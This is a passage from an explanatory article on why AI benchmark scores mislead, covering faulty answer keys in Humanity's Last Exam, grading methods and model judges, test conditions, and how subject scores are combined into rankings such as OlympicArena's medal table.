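An answer key is a benchmark's list of official answers. If the key is wrong for 10 of 100 questions, a perfect solver answers all 100 correctly and scores 90. More generally, let $e$ be the share of questions with a wrong key, $a$ the model's accuracy on the other questions, and $b$ the chance that it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,b$$

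A perfect solver has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so the highest possible score is $1-e$. In the example, a model that gets half of the sound questions right and never matches a wrong key scores 45.

Wrong keys distort the results of strong models the most. On a 100-question test with 10 wrong keys, a model that scores 45 has 55 apparent failures, 10 of which are errors in the key. A model that gets 90% of the 90 sound questions right scores 81, and 10 of its 19 apparent failures are errors in the key.

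When an answer key contains errors, a model can score higher than a perfect solver only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. It may sometimes make the same mistake as the person who wrote the question, but if this happens often, the key has probably leaked into its training data.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Several groups have checked the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, released an audit in July 2025. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the audit covered the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. FutureHouse checked the answers using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. About 30% of the official answers contradicted peer-reviewed papers, about 50% had support in the literature,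 and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

If all the contradicted answers are wrong, a perfect solver could score at most about 70% on these questions. The true error rate may be lower, since papers can be wrong and an AI agent can misread them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, which could explain a high error rate. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

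*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a lower but still substantial error rate in physics. Of 99 text-only questions that were closely reviewed and needed several steps of reasoning, 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible official answer, so a perfect solver would score at most about 84%. The researchers later dropped 11 questions, some because they were ill-posed or self-contradictory. The review excluded multiple-choice and factual-recall questions, so the rate may not hold for all the physics questions.

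The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. AI models also made eight attempts at each question, and in-house experts then decided which questions to accept. Only 668 passed unchanged. For questions that seemed fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and the in-house experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

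Not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong keys. Some had a flaw only in the worked solution, which graders don't use, and others needed clearer notation. But some keys were plainly wrong. One medical question involved a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The key placed the cause in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, and the reviewers changed the answer to the midbrain, where that nerve originates.

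Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.35% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.44% to 52.48% on the questions where reviewers had changed the wording or the answer. If the whole 10-point overall gain came from those revised questions, they made up about 26% of the test. The same calculation for the other six models in the results table gives between 24% and 29%. These rough estimates are close to FutureHouse's figure, although they cover more subjects and include changes to unclear questions.

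The new key may be biased towards answers that models tend to give, because AI models proposed some of the repairs after seeing earlier model answers. Alibaba, which ran the audit, also makes some of the models it tested. But its Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained only 8.2 points, less than GPT-5.2 did, and FutureHouse and the physics researchers also found many errors, so a large part of the problem is almost certainly real.

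### Why adversarial filtering concentrates wrong keys

Ríos attributes the high error rate to adversarial filtering, which tends to keep questions with a wrong key because a correct answer to them counts as a failure. The effect gets worse as models improve. Let $e$ be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key and $p$ the chance that the models answer a sound question correctly. If they never match a wrong key, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

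$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-p)}$$

Suppose 2% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and organisers keep only the questions where models' answers don't match the key. If models solve half of the sound questions, about 4% of the questions kept will have wrong keys. That share rises to 9% if models solve 80% of the sound questions, and to 29% if they solve 95%. Organisers who use better models to find harder questions therefore need more careful human review.

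Filtering also makes wrong answer keys harder to notice. If strong models keep disagreeing with the key on an ordinary exam, the organiser has good reason to check it. But models disagreed with the key on nearly every question in a filtered test from the start, so their disagreement does not help the organiser find the errors.

The results from Zhai and colleagues fit this explanation. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the changed questions and 43% on the whole test. Many of the changed questions had probably survived the filter because they were faulty rather than especially hard.

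### Answer keys from olympiads

Benchmarks made from past olympiad papers should have fewer wrong answer keys if their makers keep problems regardless of whether models can solve them. Contestants and their coaches have also had reason to check the official answers closely. But converting the papers can introduce new mistakes, for example if text-recognition software turns $2^{10}$ into 210.

For OlymMATH, Sun and colleagues had a silver medallist from the China Mathematical Olympiad and two provincial prize winners check and correct the problems, with at least two reviewers per problem. The paper does not give an error rate. The reviewers had the printed answers, which made their work easier but may have made them less likely to question a wrong one. The team also changed some problems with several solutions to ask for a single number, such as the sum of all the solutions, and no contest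 had tested those new answers. To help outsiders find mistakes, the team published standard solutions to the problems that all the models struggled with. These problems are a good place to look, since a wrong answer key can make every model appear to fail.

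## How answers are graded

Suppose two models must calculate the speed of a ball that has fallen 5 metres from rest, and the official answer is 9.9 metres per second. One derives the right formula but rounds the strength of gravity from 9.8 to 10 and answers 10. The other answers 9.9 after a derivation that makes no sense. Answer-level grading, which is based only on the final answer, may give the mark to the second model and not the first. A human marker would probably do the opposite. Benchmark makers handle such cases differently, and a model's score can depend heavily on the grading method and on the conditions in which the model worked.

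### Matching the final answer

In OlympicArena, the prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a box, and software compares this with the official answer. Comparing them character by character would reject 0.5 when the official answer is 1/2. But the software can't ignore every difference in form either: the sets {1, 2} and {2, 1} are the same, while the points (1, 2) and (2, 1) are different. This is why Huang and colleagues needed 13 answer types and told the models which format to use for each. Three types cover multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Most of the others have rules like these:

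| Answer type | When the software accepts an answer |
|---|---|
| Set | it has exactly the right members |
| Tuple, such as a point | the value in every position is right |
| Interval | both endpoints are right, and so is whether each belongs to the interval |
| Expression or equation | SymPy, an algebra program, finds it equivalent to the official one |
| Several quantities | all the values are right and in the requested order |
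| Several solutions | the model gives all of them |
| Computer code | the program passes every test case |

Numerical answers need some tolerance because physics and chemistry often involve estimates. The software writes both numbers in scientific notation and, if the power of ten is the same, allows a difference of 0.1 in the number in front. This rule is sensible but fails on the falling ball. The official answer is 9.9 × 10⁰ and the first model's answer is 1.0 × 10¹, so the software rejects it because the powers differ, even though it is only 1% off. If the official answer had been 1.0, the software would have accepted 1.09, which is 9% off.

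Rules of this kind mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys research on the automatic checkers that developers use to reward models during training. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of all correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58%. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer and accepts a share $r$ of the right ones, a model with true accuracy $a$ scores $r \times a$. A model that gets 80% of the questions right would score 72% if $r$ is 0.9, and 40% if $r$ is 0.5.

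The size of the error depends on the software as well as the subject. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared checkers on four mathematics datasets. One checker recognised 95% of correct answers on its easiest dataset and 86% on its hardest, while another recognised 92% and 78% on the same two. The software's settings can also matter. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), two configurations of the same answer-matching library disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs of equivalent answers. These pairs were a stress test, so the disagreement on ordinary model answers is probably smaller. Still, two teams could give the same model different scores for the same answers without noticing.

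Lists and free text are the hardest to grade. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that the model Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a small AI model trained to check answers accepted 78.7%. Gemini will have misjudged some answers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The trained checker helped most in fields such as physics and engineering, where answers come in many forms. A low science score may therefore partly reflect a checker that works better in mathematics. OlympicArena's detailed format instructions should help, but a model that solves a problem and ignores the instructions still loses the mark.

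OlympicArena uses an AI model, GPT-4V, to judge answers to the 548 problems that don't suit any matching rule. GPT-4V is given the problem, the official answer, the worked solution if there is one, and the response to grade. Students independently graded 100 of these responses, and their grades matched GPT-4V's nearly 80% of the time. Huang and colleagues reason that a 20% error rate on 5% of the problems amounts to errors on only about 1% of the benchmark. That is a fair estimate of the judge's effect on the overall score, but it leaves out mistakes by the matching rules, which grade the other 95%. GPT-4V was also one of the models tested, so it graded some of its own answers. For their later medal report, Huang and colleagues used only problems that rules could grade.

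FrontierScience uses a model judge even for short olympiad answers. Wang and colleagues give GPT-5 the official answer and ask whether the attempt is equivalent. It may accept a rearranged formula, another name for the same compound, or 6.69 in place of 6.7. This avoids many of the formatting problems, but model judges tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi describe, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct mathematics answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some judges have even approved a response containing only a colon. Error rates vary widely between judges, so these figures are weak evidence about GPT-5, but they are a good reason to check each judge before relying on it.

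### Programs and repeated attempts

Models often write a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next, so benchmark makers commonly report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them pass every test, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The top of the fraction is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts that all failed, and the bottom is the number of ways to choose any $k$ attempts, so the fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ all failed. If a model writes five programs and two pass, a single pick fails three times out of five, so pass@1 is 0.4. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 0.7. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems.

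The formula corrects a bias in the simpler calculation, which treats 0.4 as the exact chance of success on each attempt and gives $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$ for two attempts. Because 0.4 is only an estimate from five attempts, squaring the estimated failure rate gives a result that is too high on average, so the simpler calculation tends to underestimate pass@2.

Huang and colleagues had each model write five programs per problem and reported pass@1 for computer science. For overall accuracy, they counted a programming problem as solved if any of the five programs passed. The problem in the example above would add 0.4 to the subject total but 1 to the overall total. GPT-4o's pass@1 was 9.00%. Its overall score and its scores in the other subjects imply that it solved 34 of the 234 programming problems at least once, or 14.5%. Because programming makes up only 2% of the benchmark, the more generous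 rule raised GPT-4o's overall score by little more than 0.1 percentage points. On a benchmark made entirely of programming problems, the rule would have raised its score by more than half.

Giving credit when any one of several attempts is correct makes most sense when someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with good tests can run five programs and keep the one that works, but a student with five different answers to a geometry problem has no similar way to pick out the right one.

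OlympicArena gives no credit for a program that fails a single test, whereas the International Olympiad in Informatics divides each problem into subtasks that earn points separately. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard based on that contest, keeps the official scoring, so a program that is correct but too slow for the largest inputs can still earn some of a problem's 100 points. Under either rule, the accuracy of the score depends on the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave HumanEval, a well-known set of programming tasks, 80 times as many tests, pass@k fell by as much as 28.9% because many programs that had passed the original tests were wrong.

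### Grading the steps

Process-level grading scores the steps of a solution, so it can distinguish the two models with the falling ball. Huang and colleagues tried it on 96 problems from every OlympicArena subject except computer science. GPT-4 first rewrote the official solution and the model's solution as numbered steps. GPT-4V then used the official steps as a guide and scored each of the model's steps 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The score for a problem is the average over its steps. On a sample that people also graded, GPT-4V and the human graders agreed 83% of the time.

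With images available, GPT-4o scored 62.1% on this test, compared with 39.97% for final answers on the whole benchmark. The two scores come from different sets of problems, but some gap is almost inevitable, because a solution with nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth scores 90% despite its wrong answer. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have considerable untapped potential, which seems too favorable a reading. Averaging gives a trivial step, such as copying values from the question, as much weight as the idea that solves the problem. A model could also raise its score by writing more easy steps. And since the judge works from one official solution, it may reject a correct step that belongs to a different method.

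They also found that errors are concentrated late in solutions, and suggest that models make more mistakes as their reasoning gets longer. A simpler explanation could be that later steps depend on earlier mistakes. Suppose a model has the same 10% chance of going wrong at each step, and every step after its first mistake is also wrong. Then 10% of first steps and 65% of tenth steps are wrong ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$). To show that models get worse as they go on, the team would need to look at where the *first* error occurs in each solution.

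The 96 problems cover six subjects, so the results for any single subject are very noisy. In physics, GPT-4o's step score was 65.9% without images and 54.8% with them. Across all the physics problems in the benchmark, its final answers were almost equally accurate with and without images, so the 11-point drop is probably mostly chance.

### Marking schemes and thresholds

Olympiad markers use a rubric, which gives points for stated parts of a solution. This avoids some of the problems with counting steps, because an important idea can be worth three points and a routine calculation half a point. Markers can also allow for an early mistake. In ScienceArena, a model that gets a definite but wrong result in one part can still earn marks for using it correctly in the next. On the falling ball problem, a typical rubric might give most of the marks for the formula and take off a little for the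 rounding.

Wang and colleagues use rubrics to grade the research tasks in FrontierScience, but not its olympiad questions. Each rubric lists items worth ten points in total, and a solution counts as a success if it earns at least seven. GPT-5.2's score of 25% on these tasks therefore means that a quarter of its attempts earned at least seven points, and it could have earned far more than a quarter of the available points.

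A threshold can separate models that earn the same number of points. Here are invented scores for two models on five tasks:

| Model | Points on each task | Mean | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 3, 1 | 5 | 3 of 5 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5 | none |

If model B improved by one point on every task, its success rate would jump from 0% to 80%. A reader who saw only the success rates might think the model had suddenly learned to do research. The threshold also makes small grading errors more serious near seven points. Wang and colleagues' guidelines tell rubric writers to keep human and model grades within half a point of each other, but half a point is enough to turn a 6.5 into a success.

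One reason to have a threshold anyway is that a scientist may have no use for an analysis that is 60% right, and three such analyses don't add up to a good one. But setting it at seven points is a judgement about what counts as a suitable solution, and Wang and colleagues say that others could choose a different threshold or report average points. Reporting both the pass rate and the average would be better, because a pass rate doesn't show how close the failed answers came, and an average doesn't show how many answers passed.

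Rubrics also reward a solver for mentioning what the author had in mind. In a sample chemistry task about making a polymer that conducts electricity, one item requires the solver to state that one family of catalysts is more reactive than another. A chemist who chose the right catalyst for that reason but didn't mention the comparison could lose the point. The instructions also tell the judge to follow the rubric even when the rubric seems wrong, so a mistake in it has the same effect as a wrong answer key. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that grading with rubrics is less objective than checking a single number or formula.

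### How well model judges agree with experts

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so most teams that use rubrics need a model to do the grading. For ScienceArena, Zhao and colleagues compared their model judges with olympiad gold medallists. Two medallists per subject jointly graded five models' answers to the theory exams of the 2025 international physics and chemistry olympiads. The judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the official solution and marking scheme with each answer. The judges' totals were within one point of the medallists' for every model on both exams, which are marked out of 30 and 60 points.

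The judges' totals can match the medallists' partly because errors on individual items cancel out. In physics, the judges differed from the medallists by slightly less than 0.07 points per item on average. That adds up to about 2.7 points over the 40 items for each model, yet the totals differed by less than one point. In chemistry, Gemini 3.5 Flash was off by an average of 14% of the marks available for an item. Item grades still correlated well with the medallists' (between 0.83 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), so the agreement isn't just luck. But the judges are better at estimating a model's total than at grading a particular answer.

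The agreement was also partly a result of tuning, since the judges reached it only after the team had added the experts' reasons to the grading materials and written rules for known problem cases. The team seems to have measured agreement on the same answers it used for this tuning, which probably makes the judges look more accurate than they would be on new answers. The five models were also from 2025, and the medallists did not grade answers from later models, which may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

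In another test, Zhao and colleagues had six AI judges from several companies each grade Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers to the 2026 physics and chemistry exams three times. Each judge gave the same grade all three times on 90% to 97% of items. The judges are therefore consistent, but a judge that made the same mistake every time would score 100%. The differences between judges are more informative. The average physics total ranged from 27.75 to 29.75 out of 30, and the average chemistry total from 54.4 to 57.1 out of 60. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave its own physics answers the highest total of the six judges, but GPT-5.5 gave the chemistry answers a higher total than Gemini did, so there is no clear sign that Gemini favours its own answers.

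Judges have more trouble with chemical structures. Medallists often gave no marks for a description that used the right terms but didn't identify one specific molecule. Zhao and colleagues tested four judges on 50 such answers, and the judges scored 5, 8, 9 and 21 of them at least half a point higher than the medallists had. A chemistry score can therefore be too high if the judge fills in details that the model never gave.

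Mathematical proofs are even harder to grade, because one gap can make the rest of an argument worthless. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US mathematical olympiad to make 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. Two experts and a range of AI models graded these from 0 to 7. The team measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and that penalises large differences more than small ones. The experts scored 0.76, giving the same grade 58% of the time and differing by at most one point 85% of the time. All the models scored below 0.70 when given the official solution and marking scheme. The best scored 0.53 without them, because a model then has to solve the problem before it can grade the attempt.

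Some models also graded far too leniently. With the official materials, Gemini 3 Pro gave on average about 1.4 points too many out of 7, and Kimi K2.5 gave more than 2 points too many. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly assess how fair each argument was, spending more time on the promising grades. With this procedure, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its average excess fell to about a third of a point.

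These results look much worse than ScienceArena's, perhaps because Ospanov and colleagues made the planted errors subtle and measured agreement on individual proofs, where grading errors can't cancel out across dozens of items. Physics and chemistry exams also have many small parts with definite results, which are easier to check than a long argument. A judge that works well on one kind of exam may therefore need new tests before being used on another.

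Models are better at deciding whether a proof is right than at awarding partial credit. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found that models reliably detect incorrect solutions, including subtly incorrect ones, but are poorly calibrated when awarding partial credit. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) similarly found, from 1,000 graded proofs, that a cheap model with the official solution is good enough for a simple pass or fail. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a common failure with partial credit, in which the judge finds a small early slip, such as a wrongly labelled point, and treats everything after it as unproven. The same paper found that judges did better with marking schemes written by people than with ones from AI models, which is a problem for automating the whole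 process.

A proof assistant such as Lean can replace the judge. The solver writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. But someone still has to translate the problem into that language, and Lean checks the proof only against the translation. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof may solve an easier problem than the one in the exam.

### How test conditions change scores

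Even with perfect grading, a model's score depends on how the testers present the exam and how much time and help they allow.

Scores on multi-part problems can depend on whether a model answers the whole problem at once or one part at a time. Zhao and colleagues tested four models both ways, keeping earlier parts in view when they gave the parts separately. Answering part by part produced a higher score in all 16 comparisons across four physics and chemistry exams, but the gains varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 242.4 to 302.1 out of 320 on the Chinese physics exam. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 31.15 to 41.68 out of 60 on the international chemistry exam, while GPT-5.5 gained less than half a point on the same exam. Some of the gain may come from extra computing, since a model can write more about each part when it answers them separately. Zhao and colleagues used the part-by-part method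 for their main results, so scores from a benchmark that presents problems whole would not be comparable.

When a question in OlympicArena depends on the result of an earlier one, its entry can include that result as context. In ScienceArena, a model has to use its own earlier answers, even if they are wrong.

Images matter most when the answer depends on the exact arrangement of something. In Zhao and colleagues' test on image-dependent questions, models scored almost as well on average with a careful description as with the image, but about 23 points lower with neither. The drop varied widely by subject. In chemistry, the score fell from 53.72% with the image to 17.73% without any visual information, while in biology it fell only from 85.79% to 76.50%. The biology questions have fixed answers to choose from, so models can often eliminate the wrong ones using the text. The test had only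 four questions per subject, but the biology result suggests that a model can score well on questions with images without understanding the images.

Repeating a test shows how much scores vary by chance. When Zhao and colleagues ran the 2026 exams several times, GPT-5.5 scored 29.75 out of 30 in physics every time, while Claude Opus 4.7's chemistry scores varied by almost 5 points out of 60. To reduce the effect of chance, Wang and colleagues average 20 attempts at each olympiad question and 30 at each research task. A model with a 50% chance of solving each question would score about 50% under this method, but almost 100% if only the best of its 20 attempts at each question counted.

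Developers can also let a model reason for longer. In FrontierScience, a higher setting for reasoning effort raised GPT-5.2's olympiad score from 67.5% to 77.1% and its research score from 18% to 25%. OpenAI's older o3, however, did slightly worse on the research tasks at high effort than at medium. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" effort but the other reasoning models at "high", and different companies' settings may not be equivalent, so GPT-5.2's one-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro on the olympiad questions is no evidence that it is the better problem-solver.

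Tools can matter as much as reasoning time. Vals AI gives each model a workspace with no internet access where it can write, compile and test C++ programs. Human contestants can submit a program during the contest and see its score, but the models can't, so they have to decide when a solution is good enough. An earlier version of the leaderboard gave models a tool that graded their programs as they worked, so they could keep fixing a program until its score stopped rising. Vals AI keeps those results on a separate board because they are not comparable with the current ones.

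The leaderboard also reports what each result cost. These are some of the figures from November 2026, averaged over three years of contest problems. A token is a word or part of one.

| Model | Score | Cost per test | Tokens per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | $5.31 | 8.2 million | 24 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | $6.50 | 1.0 million | 32 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.9% | $1.26 | 1.0 million | 32 minutes |
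| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.8% | $11.20 | 6.3 million | 30 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 48.9% | $14.17 | 21.9 million | 4 hours 18 minutes |

The most expensive of these models has the lowest score, so spending more doesn't guarantee a good result. A model can also do badly because its token limit is too low. On 13 of the 18 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 used up its limit of 128,000 output tokens before it had written any code. Vals AI lets models continue when this happens, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 45%. If it had not been allowed to continue, it would have scored zero on those 13 problems.

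In 2024, OlympicArena limited each response to 2,048 output tokens, enough for a page or two of working. Models then were not trained to reason at great length, so a higher limit might not have helped them much. But a current model that needs 20,000 tokens to solve a hard problem would fail under that limit. Part of the difference between a 2024 score and a 2026 score may therefore come from how much the models were allowed to write.

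## How scores are combined into rankings

After grading, a model has a separate score for each subject or exam. Anyone who wants to name the best model has to combine these scores, and the order of the models can depend on how they do it. The OlympicArena results of June 2024 make a good worked case because Huang and colleagues published a score for every subject along with their ranking. The models are now far behind the best ones, so the numbers are history, but the arithmetic applies to any leaderboard. These are the percentages for the top four of the fifteen models on the official test:

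| Subject | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28.32 | 23.18 | 19.99 | 18.98 |
| Physics | 30.01 | 31.16 | 28.93 | 24.94 |
| Chemistry | 46.68 | 47.27 | 43.80 | 41.06 |
| Biology | 53.11 | 56.05 | 49.16 | 47.69 |
| Geography | 56.77 | 55.19 | 49.67 | 50.33 |
| Astronomy | 44.50 | 43.51 | 38.29 | 32.07 |
| Computing (pass@1) | 8.43 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 6.94 |
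| Average over problems | 40.47 | 39.24 | 35.09 | 33.17 |
| Average over subjects | 38.3 | 37.4 | 33.6 | 31.7 |

### Averages over problems and over subjects

Huang and colleagues average the overall score over problems, so subjects with more problems count for more. Mathematics makes up 29% of the benchmark's problems and computing only 2%. Averaging over subjects instead gives each of the seven a weight of 14%. GPT-4o ranks first either way, but averaging over subjects shrinks its lead over Claude from 1.2 points to 0.9, mainly because its five-point lead in mathematics counts for about half as much.

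Neither average is obviously right. The first depends on how many old papers the team found in each subject, which has little to do with how much the subject matters. The second makes each programming problem count about 14 times as much as a mathematics problem. Leaving subjects out is also a choice about weights. Without mathematics and computing, Claude leads by 46.6 to 46.2 over the five natural sciences.

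Averaging over problems and averaging over subjects can rank different models first. On the 638 validation problems, for which Huang and colleagues list results on the project page, GPT-4o scored 34.01% and Claude 33.54%, a difference of three problems. Averaged over subjects, Claude leads by 32.6% to 31.6%. The percentages are consistent with a set containing 244 mathematics problems and 63 biology problems, where GPT-4o solved nine more than Claude in mathematics and Claude solved six more in biology. Those nine problems add less than four points to GPT-4o's mathematics score, while the six add almost ten to Claude's biology score, so Claude gains more when all subjects count equally.

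### The medal table

Huang and colleagues ranked models with a medal table like the one at the Olympic Games. The top three models in each subject win gold, silver and bronze. The model with the most golds comes first, silvers break ties, and bronzes break any ties that remain. The overall score matters only if two models have the same medals.

| Model | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Published rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
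| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4V | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

GPT-4V should be third by this rule, because one silver outranks any number of bronzes. Huang and colleagues place it above Gemini in their table but number Gemini third and GPT-4V fourth, and they also name Gemini among the top three in their text.

This is presumably a slip, but the published numbers are easier to defend than the rule. Gemini beat GPT-4V in five of the seven subjects and had the higher average. GPT-4V's silver came from computing, where every model did badly. The computing percentages are consistent with each model writing 1,080 programs, five for each of 216 problems. On that count, 75 of GPT-4V's programs worked, 58 of Gemini's and 56 of Claude's, which left Claude two programs short of a bronze. Under the rule, GPT-4V's lead of 17 programs therefore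 outweighs Gemini's results in all the other subjects.

There seems to be a second mistake further down the ranking. Huang and colleagues put Claude 3 Sonnet fifth with an overall score of 25.53, just above Qwen1.5-32B-Chat with 24.36. But they also report that Claude 3 Sonnet scored 22.80 on text-only problems and 24.47 on problems with images, and the average over all problems has to lie between those two numbers. Its true score was probably about 23.6, which would put it below the Qwen model, since neither won a medal and the overall score alone decides their order.

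Medals also don't reflect the margin of a win. GPT-4o's gold in mathematics, won by more than five points, counts the same as Claude's gold in chemistry, won by 0.59 points, or fewer than ten problems.

### How an added model reverses two others

Adding a new model to a medal table can reverse the order of two others. This can't happen with an average, because the order of two models depends only on their own scores. Suppose a new model specialises in mathematics and computing and wins both. GPT-4o drops to second place in those subjects, which leaves it with two golds. Claude still has its three, in physics, chemistry and biology, so it moves ahead of GPT-4o although neither model's answers have changed.

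Something similar happens with the real validation scores if one applies the medal rule and lets tied models share a medal. On 22 June 2024, Claude and GPT-4o would each have had three golds, with Claude ahead on silvers. Three days later, Huang and colleagues added Doubao-Pro-32k, a text-only model from the Chinese company ByteDance. It came first in chemistry, biology and astronomy, the three subjects in which Claude had won or shared gold. Claude would then have had seven silvers and no golds, while GPT-4o would have kept its three golds and moved ahead of Claude.

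Claude would have fallen to fourth, even though it had the highest average across subjects and was second or joint second in each. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat would have been third; it scored 21.16% overall but beat Claude in geography by one problem.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. His theorem is about voting, but Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply it to AI by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. Each task "votes" by ranking the models. Suppose there are at least three models, and a rule must turn any possible set of task rankings into one consistent overall ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

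- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how they rank against each other on each task, and not on any third model.
- No single task always decides the overall order.

The medal table fails the second condition. (It isn't a pure case, since it uses scores to break ties.) A more common rule, the mean win rate, fails it too. This is the share of comparisons a model wins when one picks a task and an opponent at random. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C, which a fourth model D then joins:

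| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B have ten wins each. B beats D on all nine tasks and rises to 19. A beats D on only six and rises to 16 (Zhang and Hardt print 17, but the rankings give 16). Adding D therefore puts B ahead of A, even though the order of A, B and C is unchanged on every task.

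The theorem does not apply to averages, because they use the sizes of the scores and not only their order. But averaging assumes that a point means the same in every subject. This is doubtful in OlympicArena, where a model can guess some multiple-choice answers but its programs have to pass every test. Subjects where models' scores are further apart also have more influence on the average.

Zhang and Hardt measured how fragile real rankings are. For benchmarks that use averages, they replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on the task but keeps their order, so the task counts for less in the average. Wrong answer keys can have a similar effect on a subject. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the amount of noise in each task that would change the overall ranking most. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard that combined six tests, they could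 reverse the order of 13% of all pairs of models while leaving at least half of the answers in each task unchanged. One model moved by 45% of the length of the table.

For benchmarks that use win rates, the researchers took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models that would change their order when added. In over half of the eleven benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half the length of this top group or more. This can be a small shift, because seven of the benchmarks have only 26 models, so the top group has about five models and half its length is two places. This search, like the previous one, also looks for the worst case, and an ordinary new model would usually change the order less.

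Their most important result for a test of generality is that rankings are less stable on more diverse benchmarks, where tasks rank the models more differently. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversible pairs was 0.96 across the benchmarks that use averages, including an artificial one with random scores and one with identical tasks, and 0.61 for those that use win rates. A benchmark made of near-copies of one test gives a stable ranking but covers only one ability. A benchmark for general intelligence should include subjects that rank models differently, which makes the overall order depend more on how the subjects are weighted.

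Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of task rankings, but real ones may be easier to combine consistently. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions that make a stable ranking possible. They treat measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters and rank models by pairwise majority, where one model beats another if it does better on more of the measures. A third model can't affect that comparison, but the results can form a cycle. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

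Cycles can't occur if, for instance, there is an odd number of measures and the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure's scores peak at one model and fall with distance from it on either side. Majorities gave a consistent order in every case with three measures of accuracy, and in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

If each subject counts as one vote between two models, pairwise majority ranks the four OlympicArena models without a cycle. GPT-4o beats Claude in four of the seven subjects, Claude beats Gemini in six, and Gemini beats GPT-4V in five. This matches the order that Huang and colleagues published. Under this method, adding a specialist model couldn't reverse the order of any two of these four.

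The rules also differ in how much a developer can gain by training on a few leaked tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first overall, assuming that training on a task puts the model first on that task. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 12 tasks for pairwise majority, 13 for the ordinary average and 22 for the mean win rate.

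Raising a model's score in one subject can also be a harder way to win the medal table than to win on average score. Gemini 1.5 Pro could have passed GPT-4o's average over subjects by raising only its computing score, from 5% to 39%, which might happen if solutions leaked. To win the medal table, it would have had to come first in at least three subjects.

### Which contests count

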